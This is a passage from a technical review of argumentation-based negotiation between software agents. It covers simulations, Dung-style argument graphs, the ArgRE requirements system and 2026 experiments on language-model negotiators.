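When 40 per cent of the information was missing at the start, the agents that argued knew about 90 per cent of all the information by the end, while the others still knew only 60 per cent. As more information was missing, earnings fell in both groups, but more slowly among the agents that argued. With half the information missing, arguing cut the average number of negotiation messages by about 12 per cent, from 335,424 to 294,322. The arguments themselves added only about 0.2 per cent. Once an agent learns who holds a role, it can use that fact in every later negotiation.

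Arguing made no difference when agents had complete information, because they had nothing to correct. It also made no difference when agents had no information about roles, because they didn't know of any obligations, so they never noticed that another agent had broken one and never started an argument.

The number of roles had an effect similar to that of the number of sellers in the earlier study. As the number of roles rose from 3 to 20, agents gained more claims on one another, and a buyer that didn't know about one claim could usually rely on another. With many roles, arguing helped substantially only when 80 or 90 per cent of the information was missing.

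The arguments in this simulation were more reliable than real ones would be, because the agents learned from a built-in check whether a disputed premise was true. Even when the researchers made 60 or 80 per cent of arguments end undecided, the arguing agents earned more than the others. But an undecided argument leaves both agents' beliefs unchanged, which does less harm than convincing one of them of something false.

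Honest agents can still withhold information. Karunatillake and colleagues give the example of a supervisor who has a right to receive a thesis on time but owes the student corrections and financial aid. If the student doesn't know about the relationship, the supervisor may prefer not to mention it. When all the agents weighed their interests this way before speaking, the group earned slightly less and needed more messages. The researchers measured only the group's results, so a firm can't tell from them whether its own agent would lose by withholding information.

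### Asking for the reason early

An agent can also ask why its offer failed before it claims a penalty. The researchers compared agents that asked after a seller's first rejection with agents that asked only after its last. Both groups earned about as much as agents that argued only over penalties, but those that asked early used the fewest messages. If the seller answers that it isn't skilled enough for the job, the buyer can stop making offers and skip that seller whenever it needs the same level of skill. If the seller instead states its price, the buyer can offer that price next. An answer after the last rejection comes too late to reduce the number of offers in the current negotiation.

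The two results concern different choices, so this one need not conflict with the earlier advice to argue as a last resort. The 2004 study compared arguing with the first seller on a list to arguing with the last. The 2009 study compared asking the same seller questions early and asking them late. A buyer can follow both by making a quick offer to each seller in turn and asking for the reason straight away if it has to bargain with one of them. Neither study tested that combination, and a reason was more useful in the second market because more of the information in it stayed true.

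Agents completed more of their actions when they could trade claims. An agent that needs one skill in a certain slot, but has claims on another agent for two, can give up the claim it doesn't need in return for a higher penalty on the one it does. Agents that asked early completed 61.5 per cent of their actions without such trades, 69.4 per cent when they could trade claims from the current slot, and 71.9 per cent when they could trade less important claims from later slots. The two kinds of trade reduced the number of messages by 10 and 14 per cent respectively. Like the rewards that Ramchurn and colleagues tested, these trades are closer to offers than to reasons.

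### Ruling out many deals at once

Giving a reason can also reduce the number of messages in a single negotiation because, as Jennings and colleagues note, a critique can rule out a whole area of the agreement space.

*Argumentation as Distributed Constraint Satisfaction* (Jung, Tambe and Kulkarni, 2001) presents a computational model of argumentation. In a distributed constraint satisfaction problem, each agent chooses values for its own variables, and these must be compatible with the other agents' choices. Agents that negotiate without arguments tell their neighbours only which values they have chosen. An agent argues by sending the constraint behind its choice, which its neighbours use to narrow their own options. A slide from the project, *What is an "argument" in DCSP?*, describes agents that alternate between choosing values and passing on constraints.

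Suppose two agents have to start a job together at a full hour from 9:00 to 16:00, and one of them can't start before 14:00. If it can only reject proposals, it may have to turn down 9:00, 10:00, 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00 one by one. Stating the constraint would rule out all five in a single message.

Jung and colleagues used the model to study whether such exchanges converge on a solution and to compare strategies experimentally. Their agents were collaborative and had to resolve every conflict, so they couldn't avoid a conflict by finding another partner. According to Karunatillake and Jennings, the experiments showed that sharing constraints made negotiation easier, which is consistent with the drop in messages in their own market.

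Giving reasons is useful even when no solution exists. Hussain and Toni (2008), in *On the benefits of argumentation for negotiation*, studied pairs of agents that ask each other for resources they lack. The agents use assumption-based argumentation, a logic in which every argument rests on assumptions that other arguments can attack. Some of their communication policies let an agent explain why it refuses to give a resource away. In these preliminary experiments, agents that gave reasons were more effective at finding a reallocation when one existed, and at ending the negotiation in failure when none did. The second result matters to a busy agent because it can then stop negotiating and do other work.

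The most direct comparison is *A Comparative Study of Argumentation- and Proposal-Based Negotiation*, by Först, Rettinger and Nickles, which uses a two-player production game called the Queue-Stack-Game. A player makes a product by collecting a certain number of identical resources on a stack. Each round, each player receives random resources in a queue and must move some from the front of the queue onto the stack. If a black resource lands on a stack of white ones, the player loses everything collected so far. The players can avoid this by trading resources from their queues, but neither can see what the other has.

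Both types of agent propose the deal they like best first, then work down through less preferred ones. An agent accepts the best offer it has received once that offer is worth more to it than anything it has left to propose. The arguing agents also send justifications, such as "I can't give you six white resources, because I only have four", and critiques, such as "I don't want four white resources at all."

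If each player can hand over any of eight bundles, there are 64 possible deals. A player that rejects an offer without giving a reason rules out one of them. If it says that it doesn't want a certain bundle, it rules out eight, and if it says that it can't supply three of its own bundles, it rules out 24. After ten steps in the experiment, agents that exchanged only offers still had, on average, more than 80 per cent of their original possibilities left, while agents that argued had less than 20 per cent.

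Först and colleagues ran ten games of ten rounds under each set of rules, with the same random resources. They measured communication in statements of the form "this player gives that player these resources", so an offer to exchange resources contains two:

| | Offers only | Offers and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that ended in agreement, out of 100 | 66 | 79 |
| Average number of steps | 76 | 39 |
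| Average number of statements in offers | 113.1 | 31.1 |
| Average number of statements in arguments | 0 | 12.9 |

Each statement in an argument saved about six statements in offers. The arguing agents also earned more in the game than agents that did not argue. Both types did worse than agents whose deals were chosen by a mediator that knew everything about both players and picked the deal with the highest product of their gains.

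The agents that exchanged only offers were weak opponents, however. They went through their lists of deals without modelling the other player, though Först and colleagues note that an agent could work out part of the other's position from its offers. A better bargainer would have narrowed the gap. The agreement rates are also hard to compare exactly, because only the first round of each game began from the same position. After that, earlier deals had changed the players' stacks. As in the task market, the agents were also honest and believed each other. A false claim such as "I don't want four white resources" can rule out good deals as efficiently as bad ones.

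### What a message count leaves out

The evidence on costs is limited. Black (2011), in *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system*, found few simulations of agents that argue and named two notable examples, the study of social obligations and the study of car hire and flights. The task-market and Queue-Stack-Game studies measure cost by counting messages or the statements in them. This is reasonable when a reason is a price, a free time slot or a short list of unwanted resources, because an agent can produce and understand it almost instantly.

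The number of messages would be a poor measure of the work done by the picture agent and the mirror agent. They exchanged only three, but each agent had to construct a proof, search for objections and then check the other's proof. Suppose an ordinary offer and its reply take 2 milliseconds to process and an argument takes 200. The argument saves time only if it avoids more than 100 such exchanges, even though it counts as a single message. But an argument that takes 200 milliseconds is worth making if it prevents a delay that costs £50.

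Jennings and colleagues forecast in 2001 that arguing agents would remain a small class because of overheads like these. The task market partly supports this forecast, because a buyer with plenty of sellers to choose from seldom needs to argue. But even there, buyers that could argue with the last seller on their list did better than buyers that couldn't argue at all. A designer may therefore have good reason to give an agent the ability to argue but make it use that ability rarely.

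## Choosing between candidates: how an accepted argument changes the ranking of offers

When an agent receives a new argument, it has to work out how the argument affects its choice among the offers. *A formal analysis of the role of argumentation in negotiation dialogues* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2011) opens with an example in which two professors have to agree on a research assistant. Professor 1 prefers Carla, then John, then Mary, while Professor 2 prefers John, then Carla, then Mary. Professor 1 suggests Carla, and Professor 2 says he prefers John, who works on his topic. Professor 1 replies that Carla has published more than John and has recently done very interesting work on the same topic. Professor 2 didn't know this, and he agrees to hire Carla.

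If the professors could exchange only names, their rankings would not change. Either one would have to give in, or they would settle for Mary, whom both rank last, or hire nobody. The reply about Carla's work leads both to rank her first.

### Arguments as points, attacks as arrows

Amgoud and Vesic use Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory to explain how one reply can reorder a list of offers. Dung drew each argument as a point and each attack as an arrow from one point to another, leaving out the arguments' content and how their premises support them. He then asked which sets of arguments a reasoner can accept together.

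*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) sets out Dung's definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. Dung gave several rules for choosing among the admissible sets, and a set that satisfies one of them is an extension.

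Suppose that Professor 2 has these four invented arguments in mind before the conversation:

| Label | Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| J | Hire John, because he works on my topic. | M |
| M | Hire Mary, because she can start tomorrow. | J |
| W | John has changed fields, because the department's web page lists him under another topic. | J |
| U | The web page is two years out of date. | W |

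J and M attack each other because the professors can hire only one person.

The most cautious choice is the grounded extension. It is found by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever those arguments attack, and repeating with what remains. Nothing attacks U, so U is accepted and W is rejected. The remaining arguments, J and M, attack each other, so the procedure stops. The grounded extension is therefore {U}, which settles the question about the web page but not whom to hire.

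A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. This graph has two, {U, J} and {U, M}. In the first, J attacks M back, and U defends J against W. U's defence of J is the reinstatement that Prakken found missing from the model of the picture agent and the mirror agent. Both sets are also stable extensions, meaning they are conflict-free and attack every argument outside them.

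If Professor 2 had never learned that the page was out of date, W would be in, J would be out, and M would be in because its only attacker would be out. Every rule would give {W, M}.

### From arguments to a ranking

Amgoud and Vesic distinguish epistemic arguments, which justify a belief and rest only on beliefs, from practical arguments, which support an offer and rest on both beliefs and goals. W and U are epistemic, and J and M are practical. For example, suppose a patient has polyps in the colon. The argument that the patient may have cancer, because polyps can lead to cancer, is epistemic. The argument that the patient should have surgery, because it would prevent a death from cancer and the patient wants to live, is practical.

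An epistemic argument can attack a practical one by undermining a belief it relies on. The reverse is not allowed, which rules out wishful thinking. For example, Professor 2's desire to hire John is not evidence about John's field. Practical arguments for different offers always attack each other.

Each agent also compares arguments by strength, and an attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker. Epistemic arguments always count as stronger than practical ones. If Professor 2 finds J stronger than M, M's attack on J fails, leaving {U, J} as the only extension.

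The agent then sorts the offers into three classes, from best to worst:

1. offers with a supporting argument in at least one extension
2. offers with no supporting argument at all
3. offers whose supporting arguments have all lost

Professor 2 has a winning argument for John, none for Carla and a losing one for Mary, which gives the ranking he started with. Now add C, Professor 1's argument for Carla. The table shows what happens if Professor 2 finds it stronger than J, and what happens in two other cases:

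| Arguments Professor 2 holds | Extension | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| J, M, W, U | U, J | John, Carla, Mary |
| The same, and a strong C | U, C | Carla, then John and Mary level |
| The same, and a C weaker than J | U, J | John, then Carla and Mary level |
| J, M, W | W, M | Mary, Carla, John |

The second row corresponds to the dialogue. The third row is peculiar because Carla loses second place when someone gives a poor argument for her. She moves from the class of candidates with no arguments to the class of those with beaten arguments, although Professor 2 has learned nothing bad about her. The classes are also coarse. In the second row, John drops to the same level as Mary, although nobody has argued against him. Amgoud and Vesic suggest refining the ranking by the strength of the best argument for each offer, and letting agents argue against offers, which this version doesn't allow.

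In this model, new arguments can change an agent's beliefs and goals, but not which of two arguments it finds stronger. For example, Professor 1 can tell Professor 2 about Carla's work, but can't persuade him that a shared topic matters less than he thought.

### What counts as a concession

The idea of giving each agent an argumentation system that ranks its offers goes back to a general framework that Leila Amgoud, Yannis Dimopoulos and Pavlos Moraitis published in 2007. As Amgoud and Vesic describe it, the framework specifies how an agent updates its system when it receives an argument, and includes a simple protocol for exchanging offers and arguments. It does not specify what the arguments are about. Agents defend their best offers for as long as they can. Once the other side has rejected all of these, an agent makes a concession by proposing an offer it ranks lower.

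In the monotonic concession protocol, an agent concedes by offering something that the other agent likes better. Here, whether an offer is a concession depends on the speaker's own ranking. If Professor 1 gives up on Carla and John and proposes Mary, he has conceded, although the change pleases nobody. The same proposal can be a concession or not, depending on what came before it. If Professor 2 had given up on John and proposed Carla without hearing about her work, he would have conceded. After hearing about it, he ranks Carla first, so proposing her is not a concession.

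An agent therefore needs to know when to stop defending an offer. Mailly and Rossit propose a test they call stability, which assumes that the agent can list every argument that might still come up. An argument's status is stable if the argument stays acceptable, or stays unacceptable, however the debate continues. Suppose Professor 2 knows J, M and W. J is unacceptable for now, but if somebody might still mention U, it makes sense to keep defending John. If nobody can answer W, he should move to another candidate. With ten arguments still unsaid, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of arguments that might come up, so Mailly and Rossit translate the test into a form that existing solver programs can handle. It is demanding to assume that an agent can list every possible argument, since Professor 2 changed his mind because of something he didn't know anyone could say.

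### When exchanging arguments improves the outcome

Amgoud and Vesic judge outcomes by what the agents would choose if they pooled their arguments. An offer is optimal for an agent if it would be in the agent's top class given every argument that either side holds. An ideal solution is an offer that is optimal for both agents. A local solution is an offer that is in the top class for both agents at some step of the dialogue, given what each knows at that step.

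Their first result is that rankings never change if the agents exchange only offers. They take this as confirmation that game-theoretic and heuristic models are unrealistic, but it follows directly from their definition of the agents, which learn only from arguments. The model excludes Harsanyi's players, who revise their beliefs when an opponent holds out.

The main results follow quickly. If the agents start with no top offer in common, exchanging offers can't produce a local solution. If an ideal solution exists, some exchange of arguments makes it a local solution. To prove this, let the agents tell each other everything. At the end they hold the same arguments, and the ideal offer is by definition in the top class for both. Amgoud and Vesic then compare four situations:

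| Shared first choice at the start? | Ideal solution? | Offers alone | Offers and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Agreement only through concessions, and on the ideal offer only by luck | Can reach the ideal offer |
| Yes | Yes | Can agree on the shared first choice, which may not be ideal | Can move on to the ideal offer |
| Yes | No | Can agree, but at least one agent is misinformed | A compromise or no deal |
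| No | No | A compromise that both might regret | A better-informed compromise, if they concede |

In the awkward third row, a woman is choosing between two houses that look alike to her except that one has two bathrooms, so she prefers it. She doesn't know that this house uses a lot of energy, which she would mind. If the seller also favours it, they will agree on the sale by exchanging offers alone. If they also exchange arguments, she may learn about the energy use, and the sale may fall through.

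Amgoud and Vesic don't count this as a loss, because they hold that an agent does better to withdraw than to accept an unacceptable offer. They therefore conclude that argumentation "can improve the quality of an outcome but never decrease it". The buyer would probably agree, but the seller has lost a sale and gained nothing.

They also write that their results hold under any protocol and any strategy. But the theorem about ideal solutions guarantees only that a suitable dialogue exists, and an incomplete dialogue can prevent an agreement that the agents would otherwise reach. Suppose that both professors favour John from the start. Professor 2 knows J and M, while Professor 1 also knows about the web page and its age. If they exchange only offers, they hire John, who is also the ideal solution. If Professor 1 mentions the page but not its age, Professor 2 switches to Mary, as in the last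 row of the earlier table, and the professors no longer agree.

The proof avoids this because the agents reveal everything, which self-interested agents have reasons not to do. It also relies on other favourable conditions: there are two agents, they consider the same offers and recognise the same attacks, and arguing uses no time or other resources. Each agent adds every argument it receives to its own stock, and nobody can make up an argument, because every argument sent must be one that some agent holds. Pooled information can still be wrong. If neither professor knew that the page was out of date, the ideal solution would be Mary.

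### Persuading someone whose views are uncertain

An agent that wants a particular deal looks for the arguments most likely to persuade its opponent, which may differ from the ones that convinced the agent itself. A car dealer may recommend a luxury SUV because it pays a high commission, but argue for it by citing the smooth ride, the safety features or the prestige of the brand. Dimopoulos, Mailly and Moraitis (2019), in *Argumentation-based Negotiation with Incomplete Opponent Profiles*, designed agents that choose an offer using their own arguments and then defend it with arguments from a model of the opponent. They tested the design further in *Arguing and negotiating using incomplete negotiators profiles* (2021).

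The dealer knows the customer only partly, so the model has three parts. The fixed part contains what the dealer is sure the customer believes. The uncertain part contains arguments that the customer may or may not hold, attacks that it may or may not recognise, and conflicts in which the dealer doesn't know which argument wins. The control part contains further arguments that the dealer can choose to send. Each way of settling all the uncertainties is a possible profile of the customer.

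Dimopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with a small graph whose arguments are letters. The example below applies the same graph to the hiring case, with invented arguments in place of the letters. Professor 1 wants to argue, "Hire Carla, because she works on your topic and can start in May." He knows that Professor 2 thinks Carla needs a visa, but not whether Professor 2 expects this to delay her. Professor 2 may also believe that Carla has left the topic. That belief would conflict with a talk she gave on the topic last month, which Professor 2 attended, and he may trust the talk, trust the belief or be undecided.

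The visa can matter or not, which makes two possibilities. The topic adds four, since Professor 2 either doesn't hold the belief or holds it and resolves the conflict in one of three ways. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 profiles. Professor 1 has two further arguments he could send. An argument counts as acceptable here if it belongs to at least one stable extension:

| Extra arguments sent | Profiles in which the argument for Carla is acceptable |
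|---|---|
| None | 3 of 8 |
| "She already has a work permit." | 6 of 8 |
| "She submitted a paper on your topic last week." | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 8 of 8 |

If he sends both, he doesn't need to know which profile is the true one. In symbols, the agent looks for

∃S ∀P ∃E: θ ∈ E

which means a set S of extra arguments such that, for every profile P, some extension E contains the supporting argument θ. Checking the profiles one at a time soon becomes impossible, because 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties already give more than a million. The agents pass the whole formula to a solver built for statements of this form.

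A round of negotiation then goes like this:

1. The agent picks the offer that its own arguments rank highest.
2. It picks a supporting argument that it thinks the other agent has for this offer.
3. If that argument is acceptable in every profile, it sends the offer and the argument. If not, it searches for extra arguments that would make it acceptable in every profile, and sends those too.
4. The receiver adds the extra arguments to its own and accepts the offer if the supporting argument is now acceptable. Otherwise it says which arguments led it to refuse.
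5. The sender uses this answer to narrow down the profiles and tries again. When it has no arguments left for the offer, it drops the offer and the other agent takes a turn.

Step 3 makes the agent very careful. If Professor 1 has neither of the extra arguments, he never proposes Carla, because his argument would fail in five profiles. This holds even if Professor 2 in fact has one of the three profiles that would have led to immediate agreement. The solver can also look for the set that works in as many profiles as possible, but Dimopoulos and colleagues left that option for later study.

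This caution also affects their claim that the agents always find an agreement if one is possible. The key step of the proof relies on an earlier result about agreements the agents have already reached, so it doesn't cover a deal that the receiver would have accepted but the sender was too cautious to propose.

### How often the agents agreed

Dimopoulos and colleagues tested the method on pairs of agents with randomly generated arguments. In the experiments of 2019, each agent had 40 arguments, six of them practical, and there were four possible offers. Each percentage in the table covers 600 negotiations, with the agents' knowledge of each other ranging from complete to poor. Density is the share of all possible attacks between an agent's arguments that actually exist:

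| Control arguments per agent | Share of possible attacks they make | Agreements at density 0.15 | Agreements at density 0.20 | Density 0.15, with arguments missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 23% | 16% | (not reported) |
| 3 | 3% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| 3 | 10% | 57% | 49% | 42% |
| 6 | 3% | 58% | 52% | 45% |
| 6 | 10% | 65% | 56% | 55% |
| 6 | 20% | 58% | 54% | 57% |

Even three control arguments that made few attacks nearly doubled the rate of agreement at the lower density. In the last column, the opponent also held arguments missing from the agent's model, a quarter as many as the model contained. These extra arguments lowered the rate in every row, but only slightly when the control arguments made many attacks.

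The 2021 experiments measured how uncertainty affected agreement across more than 25,000 negotiations. Agents with complete knowledge of each other's arguments reached agreement in 88 per cent of cases. When half of the arguments and half of the attacks in the model were uncertain, the figure fell to 29 per cent. Agreement also rose with the proportion of arguments the agents shared, from half of cases when they shared a quarter to 85 per cent when they shared three quarters.

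Part of the gain from control arguments comes from the set-up, because the receiver adds them to its own arguments without question and only another control argument can attack them. The models of the opponent may be incomplete but contain no mistakes, whereas a real dealer who wrongly thinks that a customer cares about prestige would choose the wrong argument. Random graphs also don't resemble any particular dispute. The researchers counted agreements but didn't measure what the deals were worth, so it is unclear whether the persuaded agents were better off.

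### Language-model agents that negotiate requirements

In the experiments above, a random generator supplied the arguments and arrows for Dung's graphs. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes both from conversations between language models. Its system drafts software requirements, which state what a program must do. Five agents represent safety, efficiency, energy use, security and privacy, and ethical and legal responsibility, and a sixth coordinates them. All six run on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

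Each of the five agents first writes its own requirements. When two requirements conflict, the agents concerned negotiate for up to three rounds, in which one proposes, the other criticises, and the first refines its proposal. A language model then splits the record of the conversation into proposals, critiques and refinements, and three fixed rules draw the arrows:

- A critique attacks the proposal it objects to.
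- A refinement attacks the version it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique it answers.

A solver computes the grounded or preferred extension, and the proposals and refinements in it become the accepted requirements. In many comparable systems, a coordinator combines the demands into a compromise and keeps no record of the reasons. Cheng and colleagues want an auditor to be able to find out why a requirement was accepted, which matters for products such as cars that must meet safety standards.

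Their main example is a self-driving car that has to combine data from several sensors:

| Argument | Agent | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Safety | Allow 500 milliseconds, for thorough checking. | (nothing) |
| a2 | Efficiency | That is too slow. The limit is 30 milliseconds. | a1 |
| a3 | Safety | Use a fast check of 30 milliseconds in 95% of cases and a thorough one of 500 for anomalies. | a1, a2 |
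| a4 | Efficiency | The thorough check must run separately, the fast one must cover 99%, and there must be a fallback. | a3 |
| a5 | Safety | Use a three-part design that meets these conditions. | a3, a4 |
| a6 | Efficiency | Accept the three-part design. | a2 |

Nothing attacks a5 or a6, so both are accepted. They defeat a2, a3 and a4, which leaves a1 with no surviving attacker, so the grounded extension is {a1, a5, a6}. The solver therefore accepts a1, the original 500-millisecond proposal, which the agents had spent three rounds replacing. Cheng and colleagues give this set in their text, but the caption to their diagram of the same graph gives {a5, a6}. They explain that a1 records the original intention, which a later step merges with a5.

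The arrow from a6 to a2 causes the difference. None of the three rules produces it, since a6 is a proposal. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to a fourth source of arrows, a language model that looks for conflicts in meaning. Without that arrow, a2 survives because its only other attacker, a3, has been defeated. Then a2 defeats a1, and the accepted requirements are a5 and a6, as in the caption.

### What the graph added

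The researchers ran the system on five projects, including the car, a cash machine and a bookkeeping program, with three runs each. They compared it with two existing systems, MARE and iReDev, and with a version of ArgRE that blends the demands and builds no graph:

| | MARE and iReDev | ArgRE without the graph | ArgRE with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses of the relevant standards covered | 48% | 98.2% | 84.7% |
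| Similarity in meaning to the first drafts | 89.0% and 92.6% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Verifiability, out of 5 | 4.0 | 4.96 | 4.70 |
| Quality of justification, out of 5 | (not tested) | 3.07 | 4.32 |
| Running time | (not reported) | 55 seconds | 140 seconds |

Only the last two columns isolate the effect of the graph. The graph left the meaning of the requirements intact but lowered the coverage of the standards by 13.5 percentage points, a difference just short of statistical significance with 15 pairs of runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the drop to clauses that only an earlier version of a requirement had satisfied. Such a clause is no longer covered when a refinement defeats that version but omits the point that satisfied the clause.

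The graph method's gain is in justification, but the test favoured that method. Three raters scored 21 requirements without knowing which method was new. They saw the graph and a trace of the decision for one method but only the list of requirements for the other, so the higher score is hardly surprising. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another. Although the method is meant to support auditing, on average only 41 per cent of the accepted requirements had a complete trace. For the car, where an auditor would need traces most, only 19 per cent did.

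### Whether the arrows are right

A solver can compute an extension correctly and still give the wrong answer if the graph misrepresents the conversation. Cheng and colleagues checked a random sample of 20 pairs of arguments from the car project by hand and found that the three rules had classified all of them correctly. A sample that small can't rule out a fairly high error rate. If the rules misclassified 14 per cent of pairs, a sample of 20 would still contain no errors about one time in 20. The graphs had about nine attacks each, so that rate would mean roughly one wrong attack per graph, and one attack was enough to bring back the 500-millisecond proposal. Cheng and colleagues give no figures for attacks that the system missed, or for how accurately the language model sorted the conversation into proposals, critiques and refinements.

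An arrow can also mean little even when it follows the rules. The third rule uses the structure of the record, so a refinement that merely rewords a proposal defeats the critique just as one that solves the problem does. The last refinement is accepted unless a critique follows it, so the graph reflects the order of the conversation more than the merits of what the agents said. Since the rules never make two arguments attack each other, the graphs contain no loops, and the grounded and preferred extensions are always the same.

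Conflicts between separate negotiations are harder to find, because no critique links them. A language model looks for these conflicts and gives each arrow a confidence score. The researchers kept only arrows that scored 0.85 or more, and none in the main experiments did. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 added 18 arrows for the car and nine for the bookkeeping program, but the researchers don't report whether those arrows were correct.

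The main experiments missed some real conflicts. When the researchers added a round in which agents from different negotiations criticised each other's results, they found that the fast check for the car clashed with the limit on power consumption. The two requirements attacked each other, like the arguments for John and Mary. The grounded extension left both out for a person to decide, while the preferred extension, with safety ranked first, kept the fast check. Across the five projects, coverage of the standards in this setting was 78.3 per cent with grounded extensions and 86.2 per cent with preferred ones.

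An engineer who disagrees with an arrow can delete it and recompute the result in under a second, without running the language models again. A missing arrow is harder to notice than a wrong one, because the graph shows two accepted requirements and no sign that they conflict.

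## Language-model agents with and without messages

The agents in ArgRE argued because their designers built the procedure around critiques. In 2001, Jennings and colleagues expected few agents to argue, because of the work involved. But a language model usually includes reasons for an offer in its ordinary reply, even if nobody asks for them, so a designer who wants an agent that only makes offers now has to stop it from adding other text.

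Agents of this kind already make real deals. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers. They also describe Project Deal, in which employees of the AI company Anthropic had agents based on its Claude models trade their personal belongings. No person took part in the bargaining, and the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

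To learn what messages contribute to a negotiation, researchers have to run the same negotiation without them. Three experiments from 2026 did this, but their exact figures may already be out of date because the companies behind the tested models have since released newer ones.

### What words alone can convey

Most of the reasons that these agents exchange are cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff, they bind nobody, and the other side can't check them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard theory of cheap talk in 1982. In their model, one agent knows a fact and sends a message about it, and another agent then makes a choice that affects them both.

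Suppose a supplier knows how many units a shop can sell, while the shop considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The shop wants to order exactly as many as it can sell, but the supplier wants it to order 10 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the order and the amount it wants. If the shop took every figure literally, the supplier would report 60 when the truth was 50. If the shop subtracted 10 to allow for this, the supplier would add 20, so exact figures can't stay credible.

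A vaguer message can give the supplier a reason to be truthful. Suppose the supplier reports only whether demand is below or above 30, and the shop orders the middle of the reported range, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". If demand is 20, the supplier would like an order of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it truthfully reports "below". If demand is exactly 30, it would like an order of 40, which is equally far from both, so its report changes at that point.

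In this example, the supplier can credibly distinguish at most N ranges of demand, where N is the largest whole number that satisfies

2N(N − 1)b < 1

and b is the supplier's bias as a share of the whole range. A bias of 10 units gives b = 0.1 and two ranges, and a bias of 5 units gives three. From 25 units upwards there is only one range, so the message carries no information. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, apply the theory to negotiators, who may be able to convey the outline of what they know but not the details.

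Claims about price are even less credible. A seller wants a higher price whatever its costs are, so a sensible buyer ignores such claims. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons found an exception. An agent that is keen to trade may say so to keep the other side from walking away, even though it then gets a worse price.

The theory therefore predicts that unverifiable reasons will help agents avoid a breakdown in negotiations or choose among deals they both like, but will have little effect on the price.

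In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small language models play repeated games in which each player picks one of two actions. In some runs, the players first exchanged one-sentence messages. The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. The drop was almost as large in a game called Harmony, where one action gives a higher score whatever the other player does. Messages also raised the models' scores in Harmony, even though players there don't need any information from each other to choose the best action.

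### Supply contracts in numbers only

Liang and Xu tested nine models, with a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline from each of three companies. In that order, they were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI; Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash from Google; and Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba. The buyer and the seller in each negotiation ran on the same model.

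The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and retails for $60. Expected demand is either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, and the seller considers both equally likely. Everything else is common knowledge, including the profit formulas and how much each side loses from delay.

An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost $30, so the best quantity is the expected demand. This quantity yields a joint profit of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. The payment affects only how that profit is divided.

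Liang and Xu ran 2,160 negotiations with messages and another 2,160 in which the agents could send only numeric offers and accept or reject them. Efficiency here is the joint profit as a share of the best possible, with failed negotiations counted as 0:

| Models | Agreement, with messages | Agreement, numbers only | Efficiency, with messages | Efficiency, numbers only | Rounds, with messages | Rounds, numbers only |
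|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 98.8% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 2.93 | 3.39 |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% | 87.7% | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| All nine | 98.9% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 92.8% | 2.98 | 3.15 |

Messages helped slightly, though the flagship models did almost as well without them. Most of the overall loss of efficiency came from negotiations that failed. When the agents reached agreement, efficiency was about 96 per cent with or without messages. Without messages, the mid-tier models signed worse contracts, but the average barely changed because the baseline models signed better ones.

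Numerical offers were nearly enough without messages because an offer can reveal the buyer's private knowledge of demand. In the main experiment, buyers that moved first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so a seller could learn most of what it needed to know from the offer alone.

Removing the messages had a larger effect on who gained. These are the models for which Liang and Xu detected a change:

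| Model | Buyer's share of the profit, with messages | Buyer's share, numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% |

Exchanging messages helped sellers in the two OpenAI models and buyers in the two Google models. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the average over all nine models rose only from 53.5 to 54.8 per cent. The evidence for Gemini-3-Pro is weak, since a shift of that size would arise by chance about once in 30 comparisons and Liang and Xu made nine. The other five models showed no detectable change, including Qwen3-Max, whose buyers took 91 per cent of the profit with or without messages.

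A firm that turns off its agent's messages may therefore gain or lose, depending on the model. A high rate of agreement is also not a sign that the deals are safe. With messages on, 19.2 per cent of the baseline models' agreements left one side with an expected loss, although both agents had instructions to refuse such deals. The figure was 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and 0 for flagships.

### An advantage from knowing less

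When agents bargain over price alone, the only thing to discover is the worst price the other side will accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models haggle over ten cheap groceries and household goods. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller simultaneously send a price and a message. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

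The seller's reservation price for a kilogram of rice is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal is always possible. In some trials, both agents know both reservation prices. In others, one agent knows both, and the other knows only its own and the range its opponent's falls in.

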